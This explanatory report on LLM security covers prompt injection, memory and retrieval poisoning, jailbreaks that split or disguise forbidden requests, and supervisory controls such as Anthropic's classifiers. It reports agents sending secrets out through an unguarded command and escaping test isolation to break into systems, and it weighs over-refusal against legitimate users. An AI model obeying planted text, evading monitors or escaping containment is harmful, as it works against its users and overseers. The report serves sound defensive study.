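# Attack surfaces and supervisory control of chatbots, retrieval-augmented systems and tool-using agents

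## How a language-model system reads and acts, and where an attacker can enter

A large language model is a program that takes a sequence of text and produces a continuation, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Almost every product built on one wraps it in ordinary software called the harness. The harness collects the text the model will read, sends the model's output to a screen or another program, and stores whatever the next step needs. The text for each step, called the context window, is a single sequence containing the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any retrieved passages and any tool results.

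An agent that sends mail or edits files can run the same model as a chatbot or a system that answers from a document collection. They differ in the harness, the software around the model, which determines whose text reaches the model and what the model's output can do. The harness also affects benchmark scores. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite results in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Pro under one harness and 55.4% under another. They conclude that a score belongs to a model and a harness together. Security also depends on both, so it makes little sense to ask whether a model is secure without specifying what it can read and act on.

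### The loop

Zhang and colleagues treat an agent as a feedback loop in which the model observes the world only through the context it receives, and its only memory between steps is what the harness puts back. Their loop has no terms for outside accidents or for a supervisor, a trusted component outside the model that passes, changes or refuses the system's inputs or actions. With both added, one turn of the loop has five steps. Here wₜ is the state of the world at step t (mailboxes, files, bank balances, web pages), and mₜ is everything the harness has stored by then.

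1. cₜ = H(mₜ). The harness H builds the context window cₜ from its stored material.
2. aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ). The model π proposes an action aₜ. The sign ~ means that the model draws the action from a probability distribution, so the same context can yield different actions on different runs.
3. uₜ = S(aₜ). The supervisor S releases uₜ, which may be the proposed action, an altered version of it, or nothing.
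4. wₜ₊₁ = F(wₜ, uₜ, dₜ). The world changes under the released action and under a disturbance dₜ, a change that neither the user nor the system chose, such as a service that fails halfway through a request.
5. oₜ₊₁ = G(wₜ₊₁). Some part of the new world comes back as an observation oₜ₊₁. The harness adds it to its store, which becomes mₜ₊₁, and the next turn begins.

Suppose an office agent is asked to pay this month's invoice from a printing firm. The context holds the employer's instructions, the request and a list of available tools. The model proposes a search of the mailbox, the supervisor allows it, and the search returns the text of the invoice as an observation. On the next turn, the model proposes a payment. If the bank's service times out, which is a disturbance, the next observation may not show whether the money left the account.

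The supervisor can also filter observations at step 5, before the harness stores them. It can refuse a payment but cannot prevent the timeout, so control theorists would call the payment a controllable event and the timeout an uncontrollable one. A disturbance can occur at step 1 as well as step 4. For example, when a conversation grows long, the harness summarises it, and the summary may omit an instruction from the first hour.

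An attacker can usually succeed without touching the model, by changing something in the world that step 5 will include in an observation or something in the store that step 1 will add to the context. The attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can make such a change.

### Three systems, by their channels

| System | What it reads | What its output does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
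| Chatbot | Its developer's instructions and its user's messages | Appears as text in front of a person | The person's next message |
| Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) | The same, plus passages that third parties wrote | Appears as text in front of a person | The next message and newly retrieved passages |
| Tool-using agent | The same, plus tool results | Changes other systems | The effects of its own actions |

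In a RAG system, the harness converts the user's question into an embedding (a list of numbers), searches an indexed collection for the passages with the closest embeddings, and places those passages in the context window beside the question. The user did not write the collection and never sees most of it. A tool-using agent runs the full loop many times for one request. The model's output determines what the agent opens next, and so partly determines whose text enters the context window.

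A product's name is a poor guide to which of these channels it has. *LLMs in Applications*, a 2025 post by Include Security, a software security testing firm, uses the example of a customer-support "chatbot" that can reset a customer's access token, which makes it a tool-using agent with a single tool. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and two security outfits, describes a real case involving the ChatGPT application for macOS. Text in an untrusted document could write instructions into the application's stored memories. From then on, the application sent the user's conversations to an attacker's server, hidden in requests for an invisible image. The application looked like a chatbot, but it also had a memory store that outlasted the conversation and display software that would fetch an image from any server,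 and the attack needed only those two channels.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

Older software can have a similar flaw, called SQL injection, in which a web form pastes a visitor's input into a database command and so lets the visitor write commands. Parameterised queries fix this by sending the command and the visitor's values separately, so the database engine never runs a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models allow no such fix, because they do not distinguish instructions from data and only predict the next token in a sequence.

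Developers use special tags to assign each stretch of text a role, such as system, user or tool. They also train the model to follow an instruction hierarchy in which the developer's text outranks the user's, and the user's outranks anything a tool returns. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) points out that this hierarchy is only a training objective, which nothing in the architecture guarantees.

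*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well the training holds by running 14 open-weight models through 1,080 scenarios with conflicting instructions, such as different ways to capitalise the same field name. The instructions came from up to five sources (the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note). The researchers kept the wording fixed and varied only how it reached the model, and a program scored nearly 1.9 million replies. When two conflicting lines shared one message, models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the lines were in separate messages, that share was 23 to 63%. In tasks that involved tools or file writing, models followed an operator's policy less often when it was at the start of the system message than when the same words were in a labelled user message. This held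 in every configuration, with a gap of 6 to 49 percentage points. Models flagged or hedged the conflict in at most 3% of the decided replies.

These conflicts were between harmless preferences, with no attacker present, and the largest commercial models were not tested. When the developer's line came first, it won most of its conflicts in OpenAI's gpt-oss models but lost most of them to later text in Alibaba's Qwen models. Training can therefore change the result, but in these models it has not produced a ranking that stays the same when the layout changes.

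Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside the model for the cause of prompt injection. They wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the tags' effect on the activations. When they then put text that sounded like a user inside a tool tag, the classifier mostly classified it as user text, so style had more effect than the tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret, the success rate rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

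The same work also contains the best evidence that models can resist injected commands. When the team hid a plain command in a web page and asked agents to summarise the page, all but one of the models followed the command in 0 to 2% of trials. Success rose to 56 to 70% when the researchers added forged reasoning that justified obeying the same command and imitated the model's own train of thought. Ye and colleagues take this to mean that the models had memorised known attacks but had not learned to tell who was speaking. Their tests cover the GPT-5 generation and earlier, so the rates may have changed since.

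We don't yet know whether any training could make the boundary dependable. David C writes that there may never be a complete fix, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states as a conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past model-based separation. A designer who has to ship a system this year can leave the question open and plan for a boundary that usually holds but sometimes fails.

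### The attacker who is the user, and the attacker who only writes

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow the wrong party. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text as a user. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse, enters the same way. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in something the system will read while working for someone else. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, also makes this distinction, as Ye and colleagues note.

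Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Most earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. They showed that someone else could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat by placing text, invisible to a human reader, on a web page that a user opened beside it. They also described attackers publishing a page and waiting for a search to find it, or sending an email that an assistant will process. A short planted text can direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

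One of their routes falls on both sides of the division. A user copies text from a website without noticing an extra sentence in it, then pastes it all into a chatbot. The sentence arrives in the user's own message, so the role tag marks a stranger's words as the user's. A harness can record which channel text came through, but it cannot in general determine who wrote the text.

The two kinds of attacker require different supervision. A user who attacks a plain chatbot usually wants it to say something it should not, and can read each refusal and try again. An attacker who only writes content that the system reads gets no reply, or a delayed and indirect one, but a successful attack uses the victim's permissions, and the victim may not know that anything happened. Checking the user's identity does little against this second attacker, because the user is genuine.

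### The confused deputy

Getting a program to use its permissions for someone who lacks them is an old problem, known as the confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler write to the file because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the billing records were lost.

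Nothing malfunctioned in this story, because the compiler had the right to write to the billing file even though the user did not. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from both its operators and its caller, and no way to specify which it was using for a given request. His remedy was to have the caller pass a capability instead of a file name. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A caller without rights to the billing file has no capability for it to pass, so the confusion cannot arise.

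An agent with access to its user's mailbox and bank account is a deputy in this sense, and the planted sentence corresponds to the file name. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because a model blends all its sources in one sequence, whereas a programmer could rewrite the compiler to separate its two sources of authority. He repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should hold no more privileges than that party has. An assistant reading a stranger's email would have only the stranger's privileges until it had finished. The rule is sound, but it limits an assistant's usefulness, because much of what people want an assistant for is reading strangers' email and then acting on it.

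Direct attackers can exploit a deputy as well. In Include Security's worked example, a support bot has instructions to reset a token only for the account's owner. A user called Eve asks it to reset Bob's token, and it refuses. She then writes that Bob has requested the reset, and the bot resets the token and shows her the new one. The bot had an authority that Eve lacked, and the only safeguard against her using it was an instruction in the bot's prompt.

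### One planted sentence in three systems

Suppose an attacker adds a sentence to a printing firm's price list, in type too pale to notice. In it, the attacker claims that the firm's bank details have changed and instructs any assistant reading the list to use the new account for outstanding invoices.

A chatbot with no other channels receives the sentence only if an employee pastes the price list into the conversation. The worst result is then a false answer on one person's screen. The employee may believe it and send the money, but has a chance to telephone the firm before making the payment.

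In a RAG system, the price list sits in the company's shared collection, and the system can retrieve the attacker's sentence when someone asks a question that resembles it. Anyone who asks how to pay the printing firm may receive the attacker's account number, with a citation to what looks like the firm's own document. At worst, the system gives the wrong number to every employee who asks until someone finds the source and removes it. A person must still make the payment, but that person now has reason to think they have checked the number.

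The tool-using agent reads the price list while processing the invoice and can make the payment itself. The worst result here is a completed transfer that nobody read beforehand. The agent may also save the new account number as a note for next month, or put it in a message that a colleague's agent will read. Greshake and colleagues foresaw in 2023 that an email client able to both read and send messages could spread planted text from one user to the next, like a computer worm.

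The sentence contains a false statement and an order. If anyone managed to separate instructions from data perfectly, the order would have no effect. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the goal as a model that can read untrusted content for information while that content cannot change its goals or permissions. But an account number is information, so such a model could still use a false one. An agent that has to pay an invoice must get the number from somewhere, and if the only number it has read is the attacker's, it can follow its real user's instructions faithfully and still pay the wrong person.

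### Attack surfaces by component

Several surveys sort attacks by the part of the system they target. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, separates prompts and content, the indexing and the retrieval stages of RAG, tools, outside services, memory, links between agents, and the supply chain of plugins and software packages. The survey also records how long a successful attack on each part lasts. A malicious prompt usually lasts only as long as its session, a poisoned document stays in the index, and a corrupted plugin can return with every update.

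Each of these components corresponds to a part of the loop. Prompts, retrieved passages and tool results are observations. The harness stores memory and the document index. Tools and outside services determine the effects of a released action. When agents are linked, one system's action becomes another's observation. A supply-chain attack alters the harness or a tool before the first step runs. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) arranges its four layers in the order an attack would move through them. The attack enters through the context, becomes an action through a tool, persists in stored state, and spreads through connected services.

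Attackers who poison memory or a retrieval collection often seem to want lasting control. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of published attacks on agents, counts 34 attacks of this kind, 15 of which seek it. Attackers can also plant text in tool descriptions, which agents with many tools often search before choosing one. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) points to an attack called ToolHijacker, in which a dishonest description gets the attacker's tool retrieved and then chosen. The agent then runs that tool, whereas a RAG system that retrieves the wrong passage has only read something false.

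*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the point of entry matters. It tested seven agents on 750 simulated tasks in food delivery, in-store services and travel booking, with 50 tasks for each of five surfaces in each setting. A model judged whether the agent had broken a safety rule, and two people checked every verdict. Averaged over all tasks, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that reached the attacker's goal) ranged from 25 to 60% across agents. Text planted in the surroundings, such as a product description, succeeded less often, with rates of 16% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14% against Gemini 3 Flash in the in-store setting. Four of the agents failed more than 80% of the time when the attacker could alter tool results or the agent's governing instructions.

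The ranking of the surfaces is more useful than the rates themselves. An attacker who can rewrite an agent's instructions has already gained most of what an attack could achieve, but few outsiders can do that, while nearly anyone can edit a product description. A low rate on a surface that many people can reach may therefore matter more than a high rate on one that few can. The surfaces were also attacked in different ways, so the rates do not isolate the effect of position. Several of the models are now at least a generation old.

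### What a supervisor needs

If the model can fail at any step, protection has to come from a component that keeps working when the model fails. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* borrows the design of this component from operating systems, which let untrusted programs run but require permission for consequential actions. A reference monitor checks each request against a policy before the request takes effect. The paper requires complete mediation, meaning that every consequential request passes through the monitor, and that outside content can never expand what the policy allows.

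A chatbot's supervisor therefore has to see the user's message and the draft reply. Both can be checked by a guard classifier, a second model trained to recognise harmful text. An agent's supervisor has to see tool calls and their arguments, though these may not be enough. A payment request shows an amount and an account number, but the supervisor cannot tell from it that the account number came from a price list unless the harness has tracked the origin of each value.

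A supervisor also has to be able to refuse an action while refusal still helps, which means before a tool call runs or before a person reads a chatbot's reply. Even a small gap in these checks can cause serious harm. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but exempted a routine command for testing network connections. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how text planted in a code file caused Claude Code to send secrets off the developer's machine using the exempt command, so the approval request never appeared.

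The rules must also be stored where an attacker cannot change them. Include Security's fix for the support bot shows that this can be simple. The model may request a token reset, but the request carries the logged-in user's credential, which the model can neither read nor alter, and the account system uses only that credential to decide whose token to reset. Even if Eve tricks the bot into requesting a reset for Bob, the request will reset only her own token. This is close to Hardy's remedy, since the permission comes with the user who holds it and no longer depends on how the bot interprets the conversation.

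The model itself can attack the isolation meant to contain it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI agents in internal evaluations escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitor therefore has to withstand hostile use by the model it supervises. Even a monitor that works flawlessly can enforce the wrong rule, as the paper concedes, because nothing in the mechanism checks that the policy matches what its owners meant.

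For the printing firm's invoice, a workable rule would release payments only to accounts in a supplier record that finance staff maintain. The planted sentence could still mislead the model, but the transfer would fail. The rule stops protecting the firm if the agent also has a tool for updating supplier details. An attacker could then use the planted sentence to make the agent add the new account to the record before paying, and the supervisor would approve the payment.

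## A text-only chatbot: Anthropic's input and output classifiers

The attack surface of a chatbot without tools is the user's messages, and its replies can cause harm only through the person who reads them. A user may make the whole request in one message or spread it over a conversation, starting with textbook chemistry and asking for a little more each time so that no single message looks alarming.

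A supervisor can read both sides of such a conversation and stop a reply partway, but it cannot control what the user does with text already on the screen.

The best-documented supervisor of this kind is a pair of guard classifiers that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). They were designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers worried most about universal jailbreaks, methods that work on nearly every question in a domain, because someone without training needs detailed answers to a long series of questions and cannot check any of them. In the paper's simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on the results of the most successful tester. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten questions in a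 series is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes that protection, because a method that works on the first question also works on nearly all the rest.

### From written rules to a stopped reply

The designers start by writing a constitution, which lists permitted and restricted content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the restricted list includes scaling up production of restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted list essential for keeping the classifiers from refusing too much.

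A language model with no training to refuse then writes questions and answers that cover both lists. Software creates more examples with the same meaning by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques. The designers also give a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and have it generate new ones, and they add harmless text from contractors. When a new threat appears, they can edit the lists and generate training data for it without waiting to collect real attacks.

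Anthropic fine-tuned two language models on this material. The input classifier reads the user's text before the chatbot answers. Its training examples include attempts to agree on a code with the chatbot, because a coded answer could get past a check on the output alone. As the reply streams, the output classifier estimates after every token the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the harness stops the stream.

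Training the output classifier means minimising

L = λ·L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁ … t_T′)),

where the sum runs over every prefix length T′ from 1 to the full length T. The label y is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if it is not, and p is the classifier's estimate after the first T′ tokens. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, included with weight λ to limit overfitting. As training proceeds, the designers gradually replace the current estimate with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the classifier works in use, since harmless tokens later in a reply cannot restart a stream that has already stopped.

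During testing, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the replies, but a fault in the test harness let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after each flag.

### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues reported on two main versions, and the best-known figures don't all come from the same one. People attacked the first, a prototype, through a programme run with HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. Of the 405 people invited, about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten weapons questions, for up to $15,000 a report. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours on this, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model, and none answered more than five in full detail.

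Most of the partial successes came from rewording a question until it sounded harmless, or from drawing out very long answers that happened to match items on the grading sheet. The researchers think many of these answers would have helped an attacker less than their scores suggest. The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site, which made it unusable as a product.

For the second version, the designers extended the permitted list and built the classifiers on a smaller model. They tested it with automated jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from the classifiers' training data. Anthropic reports that 86% of these attempts succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and compute rose by 23.7%. The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 additional refusals.

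The version that people had attacked for thousands of hours was therefore too strict for commercial use. When the paper appeared, the commercially usable version had been tested only with automated attacks. In a later summary of the first generation, Anthropic says that a bug bounty produced one universal jailbreak.

The success rate per attempt is also a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can try again. Fifty independent attempts, each with a 4.4% chance of success, would succeed at least once nearly 90% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since many of them fail for the same reason. The hours of human effort needed to find a working method are a better measure of how difficult an attack is.

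### Judging the exchange as a whole

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two ways around the original pair of classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through harmless material, such as program code, and asks the model to assemble and answer it. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to answer in substitute terms, so that the output classifier reads what looks like a text about food flavourings. Both attacks work because each classifier sees only one side of the conversation.

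The disguises make the model less accurate. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 hard science questions using two such schemes, its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The researchers find this difference worrying because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic's remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. This also helps with a request spread over several turns. If a user divides the request among separate conversations, however, the classifier still reads only one part at a time.

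The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the old pair, so the researchers arranged their checks in a cascade. A first check that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The first check can raise many false alarms, because a flagged exchange is checked again rather than refused immediately. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, traces the idea to work from 2001 on detecting objects in images, where a first layer that used little compute rejected most of the candidates.

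In the final system the cheap check is a linear probe, a small formula applied to the activations that the chatbot computes anyway. At each token t it calculates

pₜ = σ(W·ψₜ + b),

where ψₜ stands for the activations, W and b are learned weights, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers average the probe's raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token does not condemn a whole reply. When the running score passes a threshold, the stronger classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines their raw scores as 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, a combination of this kind did better than either check alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes.

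| System | Serious breaks found | Attempts | Production traffic refused | Compute (old pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A serious break here is a method that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The counts are small, and at the old pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced only three or four breaks, so finding one is weak evidence of improvement. The three newer designs together had eight breaks in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate, which is stronger evidence. However, the bounty terms and the questions changed between rounds, so the comparison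 is imperfect.

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, but this result depends on who is testing. The bounty participants had also found no jailbreak that got the two-stage cascade to answer all the questions. According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

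Anthropic describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, but that comparison uses the 0.38 percentage points measured in 2025 on a different version. The old pair of classifiers in the table refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the new rate is about a third lower. The cascade without a probe refused less than the final system does. The saving in compute is much clearer, since Anthropic says the final system uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to run the model.

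### Ten million conversations

If a chatbot handled ten million conversations and each published refusal rate applied per conversation, the 2025 prototype would have refused 4.4 million of them. Its successor, at 0.38%, would have added 38,000 refusals, and the 2026 system, at 0.05%, would refuse 5,000.

If one conversation in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon, 10 million conversations contain 100 attempts, and a classifier with a 95% catch rate stops 95 of them. If it also wrongly stops 0.05% of the other conversations, that adds about 5,000 refusals, and fewer than 2 in every 100 stopped conversations belong to an attacker. If it wrongly stops 0.38%, about 1 in 400 does. The share of attackers is invented for the example, but unless real attackers are far more common than this, most of the people a classifier stops will have done nothing wrong. A flag can therefore justify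 withholding one reply, but it is poor evidence for closing someone's account.

The errors are also unevenly distributed across subjects. If all 5,000 mistakes occurred in the 1% of conversations that concern chemistry or biology, 5% of those conversations would fail. Sharma and colleagues found that false refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

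### Sending the request to a weaker model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, because Anthropic's tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, answers the blocked requests instead. In the terms of the loop, the supervisor now replaces an action with a less dangerous one instead of only withholding it.

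The designers had deliberately set the boundary to include a safety margin of questions that were very likely harmless. In August they rewrote the constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. The company reports that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests, but gives no miss rate. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional researchers depend on special access.

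The boundary has moved the other way in computer security. Anthropic sorts requests in this area into four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly benign. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the model went offline on 12 June, when the US government placed it under export controls, and returned on 1 July. It came back with a new security classifier, which flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

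A user who would notice a refusal may not notice a replaced answer. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic at first hid its restrictions on requests about developing frontier language models, then made them visible and apologised. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when people tried to measure Fable 5 in Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, and only a separate log recorded the switch. Evaluators who did not search the logs could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

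By September 2026, the newer Opus models displayed a notice when a conversation was switched to another model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's classifiers read everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results. A user can therefore lose access to the stronger model because of text that someone else wrote, and an attacker could in principle plant such text. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also charges for some requests that its classifiers refuse before any output appears. This makes repeated attempts more expensive for attackers, but users can also be charged for false alarms.

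### When a person will act on the advice

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, imagine a child who asks a chatbot how to prepare some food. The chatbot says to put it in a bowl and microwave it. A guard classifier would pass this reply because it contains nothing harmful, but the child may then pick a metal bowl. Refusing to answer would not help much, since the child still has the food and the microwave. The useful intervention is to specify a microwave-safe bowl in the reply. Bajcsy and Fisac argue that detecting a danger is not enough without a way to produce a safer action.

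This objection has little force against a classifier for weapons, because refusing to give someone instructions leaves everyone as safe as before. But refusal is a poor choice when the person is already in danger or will go ahead anyway with worse information. For example, someone who has already taken two medicines together is no safer if the chatbot stops replying.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, propose a supervisor that asks whether a safe course of action will still exist after the next step. They begin with a margin ℓ(s), which measures how far the state of the world s is from failure and becomes negative when failure occurs. The safety value is

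V(z) = max_π min_t ℓ(s_t),

where z is what the system knows so far and π is a way of choosing every later action. For each π, one takes the lowest margin that will ever occur, and V is the best of these lowest points. If V is negative, failure is certain whatever the system does. A related quantity, Q(z, a), gives the value of taking action a now and doing everything possible to stay safe afterwards. The supervisor releases the model's action if Q is positive, and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest Q.

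Suppose a customer has £1,000, must keep at least £300, and owes £500 in rent on Friday. A shopping assistant proposes a £300 coat. Buying it would leave a balance of £700 and a margin of £400, so a one-step-ahead check would approve it. On Friday, the rent would reduce the balance to £200 and the margin to −£100, which makes Q negative today. Without the coat, the lowest margin is £200. The supervisor would block this purchase but could offer a £150 coat.

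Pandya and colleagues trained such a supervisor, ReGuard, from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. It learned by trial and error in simulators, using outcomes such as collisions as its training signal, without labels on the text.

In the first experiment, a language model steered a simulated car around obstacles using only a written description of the scene. ReGuard, driving by itself, reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a supervisor with access to the car's true position, 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 31.7% for GPT-4o. A supervisor trained on another language model's assessment of each action, instead of real outcomes, reached 44.4%. ReGuard's main weakness was overconfidence. It recognised only 56% of the actions from which it could not recover, which are the ones a supervisor most needs to catch.

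The researchers also built a conventional guard, modelled on Meta's Llama Guard, which predicted whether the next step would cause a crash and stopped if so. It had the lowest failure rate, because stopping ended the simulation before a crash could happen, but it reached the goal no more often than an unguarded model. Adding a recovery policy barely helped, because the guard predicted a crash only when it was one step away, and by then there was often no room to steer.

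In the shopping experiment, an assistant had to get a cart under $50 before checkout, with a limited number of removals. ReGuard succeeded with 7 of 8 starting carts and the untrained Llama model with 5. GPT-4o also succeeded with 7 without special training, so this test gives little reason to prefer ReGuard over GPT-4o.

In the third experiment, which is closest to a chatbot, ReGuard could only write a sentence of advice to a driver simulated by another language model. It did this when the driver's intended move looked dangerous. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. ReGuard intervened at 62% of steps. When the driver listened only to advice that seemed urgent, safe arrivals rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard had learned to stress the danger to this driver and to write the recommended move in capital letters. The researchers supplied the correct move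 each time, so the experiment shows that training can improve how a system phrases advice, but not that the system can work out what to advise.

None of the three experiments included an attacker or a human user. The approach also needs a reliable simulator of outcomes, which Pandya and colleagues acknowledge is missing in many areas. Nobody has one for what people do after reading medical or financial advice, and user ratings are a poor substitute because they record whether someone liked the advice, not how it turned out. For now, a chatbot's designers can apply the principle without the mathematics by having the supervisor return a safer answer, such as the phone number of a poisons service, when giving no answer would leave someone in danger.

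### Chat defences on agent tasks

Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers only in a chatbot and left open how they would perform elsewhere. In *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) took up that question for other chat defences. They first tested 16 of them on 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, using two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to generate the replies.

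Two of the defences blocked every harmful answer but also refused every harmless prompt. On Qwen, Self-Reminder, which restates the safety instructions, cut harmful answers from 3.7% to 1.0% but raised wrongful refusals from 2.4% to 4.8%. On Llama, it raised wrongful refusals from 8% to 22%. A defence's error rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model it protects.

The kind of attack mattered as much. Llama with no defence answered 2.5% of the plain harmful prompts, but on a separate set of 50 harmful instructions, nine jailbreak methods succeeded 34% of the time on average. A defence that shows the model examples of safe behaviour cut the success rate of three of those methods to zero, but a fourth still succeeded in 66% of attempts.

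Mia and colleagues then tested four of the defences on an agent with tools and memory. Of the three attacks, TRACE targets the agent's planning, MINJA plants false records in its memory, and AgenticRed automatically evolves jailbreak prompts. Among the defences, Self-Eval, in which a model checks the text for harm, looked best by the usual measure.

| Attack | Harmful final replies, no defence | Harmful final replies, Self-Eval | Unsafe inside the agent, no defence | Unsafe inside the agent, Self-Eval |
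|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticRed | 25.0% | 0% | 35.1% of planning | 26.1% of planning |
| MINJA | 17.3% | 0% | 93.2% of memory | 95.7% of memory |
| TRACE | 11.5% | 0% | 91.5% of planning | 93.6% of planning |

No harmful reply reached the user, but under two of the three attacks nearly everything the researchers inspected inside the agent was unsafe. With Self-Eval running, they also judged 60% of the agent's task-related tool interactions unsafe under AgenticRed and 79% under TRACE. Self-Eval didn't prevent these because it checks the reply. A chatbot's only action is its reply, so a supervisor that inspects replies has complete mediation, meaning it checks every action. An agent may have called several tools and written to its memory before it composes a reply, and withholding the reply doesn't undo those actions. Self-Eval also raised the average time per task under TRACE from about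 two minutes to more than eight.

The samples were small: all the rates for final replies are multiples of 1/52, which suggests 52 tasks per condition. A language model judged the results. The tests did not include Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic's current checks also read files and search results, so they cover more of an agent's work than Self-Eval did.

Giving a classifier more text to check does not by itself change what it is trained to detect. A classifier trained to recognise weapons or malware would not flag a payment request based on the printing firm's altered price list, though a detector for planted instructions might catch the instruction hidden in the list.

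## Planted documents in a retrieval system: the PoisonedRAG experiments

The altered price list can mislead an employee through a RAG system only if a search picks it out of the company's collection. Before anyone asks a question, an indexing program cuts every document into passages, often of about a hundred words. An encoder, a model trained for this job, computes the embeddings of passages and questions. When a question q arrives, the system gives every passage p the score

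s(q, p) = sim(E(q), E(p)),

where E is the encoder and sim measures how alike two embeddings are when treated as vectors. The k passages with the highest scores enter the context window. A typical k is 5 or 10.

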